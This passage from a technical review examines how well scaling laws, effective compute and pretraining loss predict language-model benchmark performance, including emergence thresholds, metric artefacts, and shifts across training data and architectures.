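Whether a fit can find a break before the data reach it depends on how sharp the break is. With one break and $c = 1$, the effect can be calculated at a tenth of the break's location. If $f = 1$, the denominator is 1.1, so the curve is already 9% below the first segment (ignoring $a$), and good measurements could detect that. If $f = 0.1$, the break is sharper, and the denominator differs from 1 by about one part in 10¹¹, which is too small for any experiment to detect.

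Caballero and colleagues tested this with small models that learn four-digit addition, using the number of training examples as *x*. The break came at about 415 examples. Each point averaged over 1,000 training runs, but the fit extrapolated accurately only if it included points from at least 720 examples, well beyond the break. In a simulation without noise, it still needed points up to 415. The formula could therefore describe the break only once the data reached it. The problem is worse for Sig Figs, because a curve with one break has six constants and the forecaster had only three models.

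*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which accepts several independent variables at once, such as parameters, dataset size and training steps. It can therefore distinguish a large model trained on little data from a small one trained on a lot, which a single compute figure can't. It gave the best extrapolation on 61% of vision tasks and 89% of language tasks, although three of the five alternatives tested were cut-down versions of it. It still needs fitted points close enough to each break.

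The 2022 formula did less well in an independent test. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used it to predict benchmark accuracy from a model's true loss. It did better than an ordinary logistic curve on four of ten benchmarks and worse on six. Both had about four times as much error on unfamiliar model families and architectures as on repeat runs of familiar ones. Hu and colleagues' own predictor, a neural network trained on past training runs, cut the average error from 3.56 to 1.99 percentage points. But it needs data from the first 20% of a run to predict the rest, so it can't forecast a model whose training hasn't started. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) replaces the single best curve with a probability distribution, on the grounds that these extrapolations are inherently uncertain.

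*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) provides the best evidence that a turn in a trend can be predicted. Wu and Lo tested 56 models and grouped benchmark questions by difficulty. As compute increased, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell, and rose again. The two patterns roughly cancelled, so the overall score stayed flat until both groups were improving. Wu and Lo fitted a separate polynomial to each group, using only models below the point where the overall score began to rise, and predicted the later rise on three datasets better than a sigmoid did.

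This shows that a flat total can hide useful changes. However, the take-off point was located by hand on the full curve, and the polynomials' degrees were chosen after the shapes were known, neither of which a forecaster could do in advance.

### Equal compute, unequal models

All of this assumes that the models differ mainly in compute, which is often false across model families. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. They mostly plotted these against training compute, but cautioned that "there is not a single proxy that adequately captures all aspects of scale". On a test of basic arithmetic, GPT-3 rose above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, while Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³.

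Sig Figs gives two closer comparisons. The largest GPT-3 model and the largest OPT model, from Meta, each had 175 billion parameters and used about 315 zettaFLOPs of training compute. McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-3 fell well below chance while OPT stayed near it. Gopher and Chinchilla, at 546 and 563 zettaFLOPs, split in the same way. Their difference could come from how they divided compute between model size and data. That can't explain the difference between GPT-3 and OPT, which must come from the content of the training data or other details of training.

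A FLOP spent on repetitive or badly filtered text improves a model less than one spent on good data. Algorithmic progress, meaning better architectures and training methods, lets newer models perform better with the same compute. Overtraining makes a model perform worse than it could for its training compute. Developers often do it anyway, training a small model on far more data than would minimise its loss for the budget, because a small model is cheaper to run. Tokens per parameter can vary widely even within a family, as with PaLM 8B, which had about 98, and PaLM 540B, which had 1.4.

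The usual fix is to use effective compute, which is the compute a fixed reference recipe would need to match a model's result. Researchers estimate it by training reference models at several compute budgets, fitting loss against compute, and finding the budget at which the reference reaches the new model's loss. The Chinchilla loss formula, with its corrected constants, can illustrate the calculation, using the best possible split between parameters and tokens as the reference.

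| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Actual compute, 6*ND* | Predicted loss | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 2.000 | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| PaLM 540B | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.950 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Invented overtrained model | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.022 | 1.3 × 10²³ |

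Half of Gopher's compute was in effect wasted, and PaLM's lead over Chinchilla shrinks from a factor of 4.3 in raw compute to 2.5 in effective compute. The invented model used more raw compute than Chinchilla but has less than a quarter of Chinchilla's effective compute. These figures correct only for how compute was split between model size and data. The formula treats all tokens as equally good and all training recipes as the same, so correcting for data quality or algorithmic progress requires new measurements.

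A common shortcut is to measure a new recipe's advantage in small runs and multiply the planned compute by it. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is $kC^{-p}$ for the reference and $k'C^{-q}$ for the new recipe. Setting the two equal gives

$$C_{\text{eff}} = \left(\frac{k}{k'}\right)^{1/p} C^{\,q/p}.$$

The multiplier $C_{\text{eff}}/C$ is constant only if $p = q$. Otherwise an advantage measured in small runs grows or shrinks with scale.

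Without the shortcut, researchers have to calculate effective compute by converting the finished model's loss into FLOPs, so it ranks models exactly as loss does. If they match benchmark scores instead, effective compute becomes a capability score in units of compute. Either way, the developer can't know it before training, and knowing the figure in advance is the main advantage of raw compute.

Using effective compute instead of raw compute would not have corrected the Sig Figs forecast. Effective compute, calculated with the Chinchilla formula, puts the four PaLM models in the same order as raw compute. Changing the axis changes the spacing between the points, but accuracy still falls across the first three models and jumps at the fourth.

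## Task performance compared at equal pretraining loss

Effective compute ranks finished models by their loss, so a researcher can plot behaviour directly against loss. The main evidence for doing so comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). Other groups have since tested its claims, with mixed results.

### One corpus, many sizes

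Du and colleagues trained all their models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with one tokenizer and one architecture. They trained the three main models, which had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 3, 3 and 2.5 trillion tokens respectively. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a checkpoint (a copy of the partly trained model) and tested it on 12 datasets. The datasets cover six kinds of task, each in English and Chinese, and all measure capability rather than disposition.

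A checkpoint from the middle of a training run is an imperfect substitute for a finished model. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run to shrink the size of each adjustment, and the checkpoint has missed the later reductions. Du and colleagues therefore also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. These models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

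In both experiments, models of different sizes fell largely on one curve per dataset when plotted against loss. Plotted against compute, the three main models followed separate curves on most tasks. The Chinchilla formula, with its corrected constants, shows how different the compute behind equal losses can be:

| Parameters | Tokens needed for a predicted loss of 2.18 | Training compute (FLOPs) |
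|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3 trillion | 2.7 × 10²² |
| 6 billion | 138 billion | 5.0 × 10²¹ |
| 32 billion | 47 billion | 9.0 × 10²¹ |

If equal loss means equal performance, these three models should do equally well, although the first used more than five times as much compute as the second. (The formula describes DeepMind's data, so its 2.18 is not comparable with the losses below.)

The correlations below between loss and score for the three main models are negative because scores rise as loss falls. Spearman's coefficient measures how well loss predicts the order of the scores, and Pearson's measures how close the points come to a straight line.

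| Task | English dataset | Spearman | Pearson | Chinese dataset | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA | −0.996 | −0.994 | NLPCC-KBQA | −0.984 | −0.982 |
| Common sense | HellaSwag | −0.996 | −0.994 | ClozeT | −0.986 | −0.985 |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | −0.977 | −0.963 | C3 | −0.988 | −0.993 |
| What a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | −0.978 | −0.988 | CLUEWSC | −0.947 | −0.972 |
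| Exams | MMLU | −0.804 | −0.903 | C-Eval | −0.831 | −0.884 |
| Maths word problems | GSM8K | −0.975 | −0.874 | GSM8K-Chinese | −0.948 | −0.829 |

High correlations don't quite establish that the sizes share a curve. A Pearson correlation of −0.994 leaves 1.2% of the variance unexplained, so the typical distance from the line is about 11% of the standard deviation of the scores. If that standard deviation were 15 points, the 32B model could score a point or two higher than the 1.5B model at every loss without weakening the correlation much. Neighbouring checkpoints are also nearly the same model, so their scores are not fully independent evidence. Du and colleagues judged the overlap from the plots. A stricter test would add parameter count to the fit and check whether it improves the predictions.

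### Average loss and loss on the answers

It is partly unsurprising that loss predicts test scores. A model's probability of producing the correct answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = e^{-\ell(y \mid x)},$$

where $\ell(y \mid x)$ is the model's loss on that answer. Pretraining loss is the same kind of quantity, averaged over all the training text. If loss fell in step on every kind of text, the average would determine the loss on the answers.

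Du and colleagues give two reasons why this need not happen. The first is that loss differs between documents, and the answers to a benchmark resemble only a small part of the corpus. If 1% of a corpus is mathematics, a model with a loss of 2.00 on everything has the same average loss as one with 1.99 on ordinary text and 2.99 on mathematics. On mathematics, the first model typically gives the right token a probability of 13.5%, and the second model only 5%. The second reason is that the corpus may contain nothing like the task. Performance then depends on how well the model generalises, which can vary with its size even when the training loss is the same.

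The single curves therefore suggest that, with the corpus and architecture fixed, large and small models spread their improvement over different kinds of text in much the same way. Loss on the mixed corpus predicted the English and Chinese scores about equally well. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that the evidence is correlational and suspect that a common cause drives both loss and ability. That matters less for forecasting than for explanation, as long as the new model comes from the same training process. If the process changes, the common cause may no longer move loss and ability together.

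### The threshold at 2.2

On eight of the 12 datasets, scores improved steadily from the start. On MMLU, C-Eval and the two versions of GSM8K, they stayed near chance (25% for MMLU) until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

Du and colleagues attribute the delay to difficulty. RACE and MMLU are both multiple-choice exams, but RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires outside knowledge. Du and colleagues don't explain why four such different datasets share a threshold. None of the 28 smaller models rose clearly above chance on these datasets, so the estimate of where the threshold lies is based on three training runs.

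The correlations also suggest that the threshold is less sharp for GSM8K than for MMLU. Where scores are flat, noise determines their order, which would explain MMLU's weaker Spearman coefficient of −0.804. GSM8K's coefficient is −0.975 with the same checkpoints and supposedly the same threshold, so its scores were probably already rising slowly before the loss fell to 2.2.

Wei, Tay and colleagues had defined emergent abilities by model size. Du and colleagues replace size with loss, so that an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. With performance rescaled so that chance is 0, they write

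$$\text{performance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is the threshold and $f$ increases as the loss $L$ falls. For a fixed amount of training data, loss depends on parameter count roughly as $L = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, where $L_\infty$ is the loss of an infinitely large model trained on those data. Performance therefore leaves chance at

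$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

More data lowers $L_\infty$ and so reduces the model size needed to reach the threshold $\eta$. With an illustrative threshold of 2.1 and the corrected Chinchilla constants, a model trained on 300 billion tokens would need about 12 billion parameters, while one trained on 3 trillion tokens would need only about 3.7 billion. On a plot against model size, a fixed loss threshold therefore appears to move as the amount of data changes. If $L_\infty$ is above $\eta$, no model trained on that amount of data reaches the threshold, however large it is.

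### Whether the metric creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, had proposed that many sudden gains come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model must get five tokens right to earn any credit, and that its errors are independent:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
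|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The third column falls evenly, while the second starts near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found the same contrast in GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. As model size increased, accuracy on the longer answers jumped, but the number of token edits needed to correct an answer fell smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the small models were above chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities listed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. They concluded that some reported cases of emergence were artefacts, but did not rule out emergence in general.

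Berti and colleagues question whether counting token edits measures arithmetic at all. If a model answers 2724 instead of 9724, it may have only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000.

Du and colleagues tested the explanation by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the true value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. The turn near the threshold still appeared under both metrics.

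The Brier score improved before the threshold, but the models may not have been learning to answer the questions. When the correct answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that always picks option A with certainty has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without learning anything about the questions. Only scores below 0.75 count as progress, and the models reached them only after the threshold.

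Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) later reached a compatible result for multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They used five model families and calculated, for each question, how closely the score correlated with training compute. When the score was the log probability of the correct answer, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a science test. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of all the listed options, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for only 40% of questions, and using the Brier score did not restore it.

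A smooth curve for the probability of the correct answer can be useless for predicting the exam score, because the wrong options can gain probability too. If the correct option rises from 2% to 20% while the three wrong ones together rise from 6% to 60%, the model has learned what an answer looks like but still puts only a quarter of the four options' total probability on the correct one.

So the metric does not fully explain the delay on multiple-choice exams. This is less certain for GSM8K, because Du and colleagues did not rescore it with a continuous metric. GSM8K is scored by exact match, the kind of scoring that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo blame.

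Chance differences between training runs may also cause jumps. Berti and colleagues describe experiments from 2026 in which researchers repeated training with many random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. Near the scale where a breakthrough appeared, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded, and the share of successes rose smoothly with scale. With only one run per size, a gradual rise in the odds of success can look like a sharp threshold.

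### A recurring pattern and a shared curve

Du and colleagues checked their finding on two other model families. For Meta's LLaMA, they took losses and scores on six tasks from published plots. Most points from the four model sizes followed one trend, but early in training the 65B model did worse than smaller ones at the same loss. They suggest this may be due to smoothing in the published plots. For Pythia, a family of open research models, they computed each checkpoint's loss on The Pile, and models of all sizes again followed one curve on each of six tasks.

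Each family had its own plot and loss scale. The check therefore shows that the pattern recurs within LLaMA and within Pythia, where models of different sizes score about the same at equal loss, but not that one curve fits all three families. Testing that would require predicting LLaMA's scores from its losses using the curve fitted to the original models. The fit transfers, in the sense used earlier, only if such predictions succeed.

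We can't run this test with the published losses, because each depends on the model's own tokenizer and training text. A loss of 2.2 nats per token equals 0.79 bits per byte if the tokenizer averages 4 bytes per token, but 0.91 if it averages 3.5. Du and colleagues suggest measuring all models on one public text, but models trained on different corpora may still follow different curves (see the next section).

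Neither model family provided a test of the threshold. The largest Pythia model was still at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta had not published LLaMA's checkpoints or its curves on those datasets. The figure of 2.2 is therefore specific to one corpus and one tokenizer, and can't be used to predict when another developer's models will start to score above chance on these benchmarks.

### Equal loss, unequal performance

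*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of LLaMA. Checkpoints of the 3B, 7B and 13B models with the same loss scored alike on MMLU and GSM8K, even after further training on the task. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that task performance follows a single curve against loss across several model sizes and ways of stretching a limited supply of data. It measures performance by average accuracy on five easier tasks and by loss on the correct answer for harder ones, so it supports the shared curve but does not test the threshold.

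Those models differ mainly in size and data. Changing the architecture or the training settings gives less consistent results. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compares Llama models with Mamba, which has a different architecture, and finds that models with similar loss on the same training data also have similar losses on many tasks. But *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes two models trained on the same 250 billion tokens, where the one with 64 wide layers had a clearly lower training loss than the one with 256 narrow layers but did slightly worse on tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small. In three of its five groups of models, some with similar losses performed differently.

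The most systematic exception is in mixture-of-experts models. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that errors on several kinds of task followed pretraining loss closely, whatever share of the parameters was active. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found the same for TriviaQA and HellaSwag but not for mathematics. They trained models on 125 billion tokens and varied the width, the number of experts (the blocks the network chooses from) and how many experts handled each token.

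Adding experts while keeping the number used per token fixed steadily lowered the training loss, but performance on GSM8K improved at first and then got worse. At equal training loss, models that used more experts per token did better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning and taking the most common of 128 answers both raised the scores but did not change this pattern.

A forecaster who fitted GSM8K scores against loss would therefore have predicted gains from extra experts where Nakamura and colleagues measured declines. This exception matters because many leading models now use a mixture-of-experts architecture. Du and colleagues listed it among the designs they had not tested.

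### Finding a threshold in advance

Developers can forecast a planned model's loss from its size and data, then read the expected performance off the fitted curve. This works only where performance on the curve has already risen above chance.

Test scores alone can locate the threshold $\eta$ only after some model has crossed it. According to the threshold formula, performance is 0 at every loss above $\eta$. If every existing model scores at chance on a task, any $\eta$ below the lowest loss measured so far fits the data perfectly, including a value that no model will ever reach.

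Snell and colleagues found a partial way around this by using more than the ordinary scores. When they fine-tuned weak models on a task, performance left chance at a higher loss, and more fine-tuning data moved that point further. They fitted the shift as

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

where $E$ is the loss at which performance starts to rise and $D$ is here the number of fine-tuning examples. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

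Using only checkpoints of the 3B model, they predicted the threshold to within 0.1 on four benchmarks. When they also held back the stronger checkpoints, they could still predict the threshold on MMLU from models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model past it. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (a grammar test) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. They contrast this with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which covered a 1,000-fold range of compute but concerned abilities already above chance. Ruan and colleagues approach the same problem with capability scores instead of loss.

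An error of 0.1 in loss can also mean a large error in predicted model size. In a further trial, Snell and colleagues estimated that Llama 2 would start to solve problems from APPS, a hard programming benchmark, at a loss about 0.15 below that of its 70B model. They converted this to roughly 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no model of that size to check the estimate against. At that rate, an error of 0.1 would change the predicted size by nearly a factor of three.

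## Loss-based fits when the training data change

Du and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, which may be why models of different sizes fell on one curve. Developers usually train their next model on different data, and often change the architecture, tokenizer and training settings as well. Whether an old curve still applies depends on which of these changes shift it.

### Changing one factor at a time

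The largest test is *LLMs on the Line*, in which Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared over 6,000 checkpoints. They trained Llama and Mamba models of up to 420 million parameters, changed one part of the setup, retrained from scratch, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. They also included public models of up to 20 billion parameters.

Their curves relate one loss to another. The method and the formula, a shifted power law, come from Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*:

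$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_{x|p})^{\kappa} + E_{y|p}$$

Here $p$ is the training data, $L_x$ is a model's loss on some general text $x$, and $L_y$ is its loss on the correct answers to a test $y$. $E_{x|p}$ and $E_{y|p}$ are the lowest losses on $x$ and $y$ that a model could reach with unlimited size and unlimited data of type $p$. $K$ sets the scale, and $\kappa$ sets the curvature. If $\kappa$ is 1, the relation is a straight line. If $\kappa$ is below 1, each further drop in $L_x$ brings a larger drop in $L_y$, and if it is above 1, each brings a smaller one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues mostly found values below 1 for test questions. They found values above 1 for loss on code when the models were trained on text with little or no code.

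The constants depend on $p$, so changing the training data can move the curve. In the same fits, a model with unlimited training on one corpus would still predict a second corpus less accurately than a model trained on that second corpus.

To compare models with different tokenizers, Mayilvahanan and colleagues converted losses to bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{\ln 2} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}},$$

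where $L$ is the loss in nats per token. This is the number of bits the model would need to encode the text, divided by the text's length in bytes.

Changing the training data produced an area of 0.22 between the old and new curves over a range of 2 bits per byte, an average gap of 0.11. Changing the tokenizer produced an area of only 0.01, and changing the architecture, model size, optimiser settings or context length (how much text the model reads at once) produced an area of 0.02 in each case. The architecture change was drastic, since Llama is a transformer, which can look back at every earlier token, while Mamba compresses what it has read into a running summary.

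The paper also compares individual models after about 8 billion training tokens. The table below shows loss per token, so lower is better. The last three columns give the loss on correct answers.

| Training data | Architecture | Loss on FineWeb-Edu text | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 5.27 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 5.73 | 2.24 |
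| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 6.07 | 4.51 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 5.96 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 6.34 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 6.25 | 5.33 |

The last four models have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. But the two trained on C4, a general web corpus, do better on HellaSwag and worse on MMLU than the two trained on The Pile. A single correction for data quality can't account for both differences, because they go in opposite directions.

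Architecture makes some difference on individual tests. The two FineWeb-Edu models differ in loss by 0.46 on ARC-Easy, so Mamba typically gives each token of the right answer about 1.6 times the probability that Llama does.

One set of public models also lay off the curve, possibly because they use the same weights to read tokens and to predict them, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test this explanation. They thought other architectures were unlikely to matter much, but did not test mixture-of-experts models. Nakamura and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models with equal training loss could perform differently at mathematics. *Parameters vs FLOPs* also reports that sparser models did worse on some tasks at a similar loss, and suggests that this may be because they use less computation to answer.

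These results are for the loss on correct answers, not accuracy. Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge followed the power law even though its accuracy never rose above chance. As with the multiple-choice exams in the previous section, a model can assign more probability to the right option without choosing it more often.

### Which tasks scale predictably

Accuracy is less regular. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* that loss predicts task performance. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that this claim covered only averages over many carefully selected tasks.

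Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 individual tasks in that study. They looked for scores that follow a straight line once the loss has been transformed, for example

$$y = a\,e^{cL} + b,$$

where $y$ is the score, $L$ the loss on held-out text, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ fitted constants. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved in this smooth and predictable way. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

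| Pattern | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | It follows an S-curve, with a steep rise that is hard to foresee |

An average can still be predictable when most of the tasks in it are not. If each of 46 tasks has independent noise of 5 percentage points, their average has noise of only about 0.7 points. Rises and falls on different tasks can also cancel out. A predictable average may be enough for a developer who wants to know whether the next model will be better overall, but not for someone worried about one particular ability.

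The 39% is specific to this set of models and tests. Lourie, Hu and Cho give no numerical threshold for calling a task predictable, so another reader might sort some borderline cases differently. They also compared ten of the tasks with results from a second project, using 200 checkpoints from models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in the first project and scaled cleanly in the second, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first project but looked trendless in the second because the second project's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

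Some of the irregularity therefore comes from how researchers test models rather than from the models. This is encouraging for anyone designing a new evaluation, but a clean fit in one lab's setup may not hold in another's.

### The text on which loss is measured

A forecaster who compares models trained on different corpora has to measure their losses on a common text. Lourie, Hu and Cho show that the choice of text can reverse the result. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes code, measuring loss first on C4 and then on a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

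| Test | At equal loss on C4 text | At equal loss on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | The two corpora look the same | C4 looks much better |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

The likely reason is that C4 contains very little code. Suppose that a C4 model and a RedPajama model both have a loss of 3.0 on C4 text, and answer 30% and 34% of the CoQA questions correctly. The RedPajama model has a loss of 1.5 on code. A C4 model would have to be much stronger in general to predict code that well, and by then it might answer 45% of the questions. Compared at a code loss of 1.5, C4 now looks like the better corpus, although no model's answers have changed. (These figures are invented.)

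This reversal can't happen with a single training corpus as long as the shifted power law holds, because loss on code then rises and falls with loss on C4. Switching from one loss to the other stretches the horizontal axis but keeps the models in the same order. With two training corpora, the relation between the two losses is different for each corpus, so switching moves one corpus's curve relative to the other's.

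Loss is a problematic variable for forecasts across developers because each developer trains on a different mixture of data, and no validation text is neutral between them. A text that resembles one developer's data makes that developer's models look more capable than they are on most tasks.

### Why a shared curve may not extrapolate

Mayilvahanan and colleagues call the relation between losses predictable, while Lourie, Hu and Cho call scaling laws for tasks unreliable. Apart from the difference between loss and accuracy, the two papers answer different questions. Suppose that each set of training data $p$ has its own function $g_p$, and that every model trained on those data scores

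$$y = g_p(L),$$

whatever its size or architecture. Nothing in this statement requires $g_p$ to be smooth, or even to keep moving in one direction.

Lourie and Cho make this point themselves in a later paper with other co-authors, *Small-Scale Experiments*, which calls the relation the perplexity–capability correspondence (perplexity is $e^L$, so equal perplexity means equal loss). Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu and tested them on six multiple-choice tasks. On each task, models of different sizes, training lengths and even randomly chosen architectures fell along a single curve, though sometimes a noisy one. The curve's shape varied a lot between tasks and was not always monotonic.

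Models this small are a weak test of the correspondence on hard exams. If every model is guessing, they all score at chance whatever their loss, so the shared curve is a flat line. Most of the evidence comes from the easier tasks, such as ARC-Easy.

Suppose models with losses of 3.2, 3.0 and 2.8 score 40%, 35% and 42% on a task. If a developer trains a new architecture on the same data and it reaches a loss of 3.0, a forecaster can use the correspondence between loss and score to predict a score of about 35%. The forecaster can't do the same for a loss of 2.6, where there are no measurements. That prediction requires a curve whose shape can be extended, and only a minority of the 46 tasks had one.

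Lourie and colleagues avoid the second problem by comparing model designs instead of forecasting capabilities. They ask which of two designs reaches a given loss with less compute. In their example, the designs differ in whether a transformer's normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, come before or after its main operations. Both designs fell on the same curve of accuracy against loss, so comparing losses was enough to tell which was better.

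Even then, they could not say with confidence which design would do better at much larger scales. When they fitted a separate lowest possible loss for each design, the fits predicted that normalising afterwards would eventually do better. When they fitted one shared value, the fits predicted that normalising beforehand would stay ahead. The lowest possible loss is hard to estimate from small models, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that this difficulty is also the main reason their own extrapolations fail.

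Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the correspondence no longer holds when the data change. They therefore recommend their method for research that improves the model while keeping the data fixed, not for research on the data.

### Equal loss and later training

A different objection is that two models can have the same loss, and even the same training data, without being equally good. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, demonstrated this on artificial text. They had built the text generators, so they knew the true probability of every token and therefore the lowest loss any model could reach. They trained models to fill in masked words until the models' loss was close to that minimum. Then they trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to see how useful these were for other tasks.

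| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Trained to transfer badly | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has a perfect loss but the worst scores. At nearly the same loss, larger models also scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher than smaller ones, depending on the dataset. Accuracy kept rising with further training after the loss had stopped falling.

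Liu and colleagues found that accuracy tracked flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. They measured it with the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each parameter. At a minimum, adding independent random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter raises the loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\text{Tr}(H),$$

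so a smaller trace means a flatter minimum. On a third task, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the one trained to transfer badly had 19.3 and 50.2%. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that ordinary training drifts towards flat minima. Text is partly unpredictable, so the training updates stay noisy even at the lowest loss, and this noise pushes the parameters towards flatter regions.

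This conflicts with the shared curves less than it appears to. Two models that assign the same probabilities to the same text will answer a prompt from that text in the same way. The lookup table performs worse only when someone trains a classifier on top of it. The experiment therefore shows that models with equal loss can differ in how well they adapt to further training, but not that they answer ordinary prompts differently. These models were also much closer to the lowest possible loss than real language models are.

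However, developers almost always train their models further, and ordinary language models now provide similar evidence. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models trained without lowering the learning rate did worse before fine-tuning and better after it. Lowering the rate left models in regions of the loss landscape that were 2 to 3 times sharper. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had a pretraining loss of 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1. Raising the weight decay to 0.3 and 1.0 worsened the loss to 2.621 and 2.706, but both of these models were noticeably better after fine-tuning, so ranking the three by pretraining loss would have put the weakest fine-tuned model first.

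It is less clear that flatness should become a second independent variable. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested flatness as a predictor of quality on 224 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, trained for four business tasks. Within groups of runs that shared a model, task and fine-tuning method, lower loss on held-out task examples (not pretraining loss) went with higher quality, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88. Flatness was a weaker predictor in every group, and in one its correlation with quality had the opposite sign from the one expected. It also did not reliably rank runs with similar loss.

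O'Neill and colleagues say this does not refute Liu and colleagues, because they varied only the learning rate and batch size and tested each model on the task it was trained for. When they changed the optimiser instead and tested general instruction-following, flatter models did better. The score's rank correlation was −0.71 with sharpness, compared with −0.36 with loss. This result comes from only eight checkpoints, so it justifies running a larger test but not fitting behaviour against flatness.

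### Moving a fit to new data

Models trained on the old data are still useful after the training data change. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 models on six corpora, ranging from educational web pages to pure code, and paired models with the same number of parameters and training tokens but different corpora. The shifted power law also related the losses within these pairs, so researchers can use it to translate a scaling law from one corpus to another.

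The translation needs only a few models trained on the new corpus. With eight, it explained 98.6% to 99.1% of the variance in loss across all 88 models trained on that corpus. A new scaling law fitted to the same eight models explained 45.0% to 97.5%.

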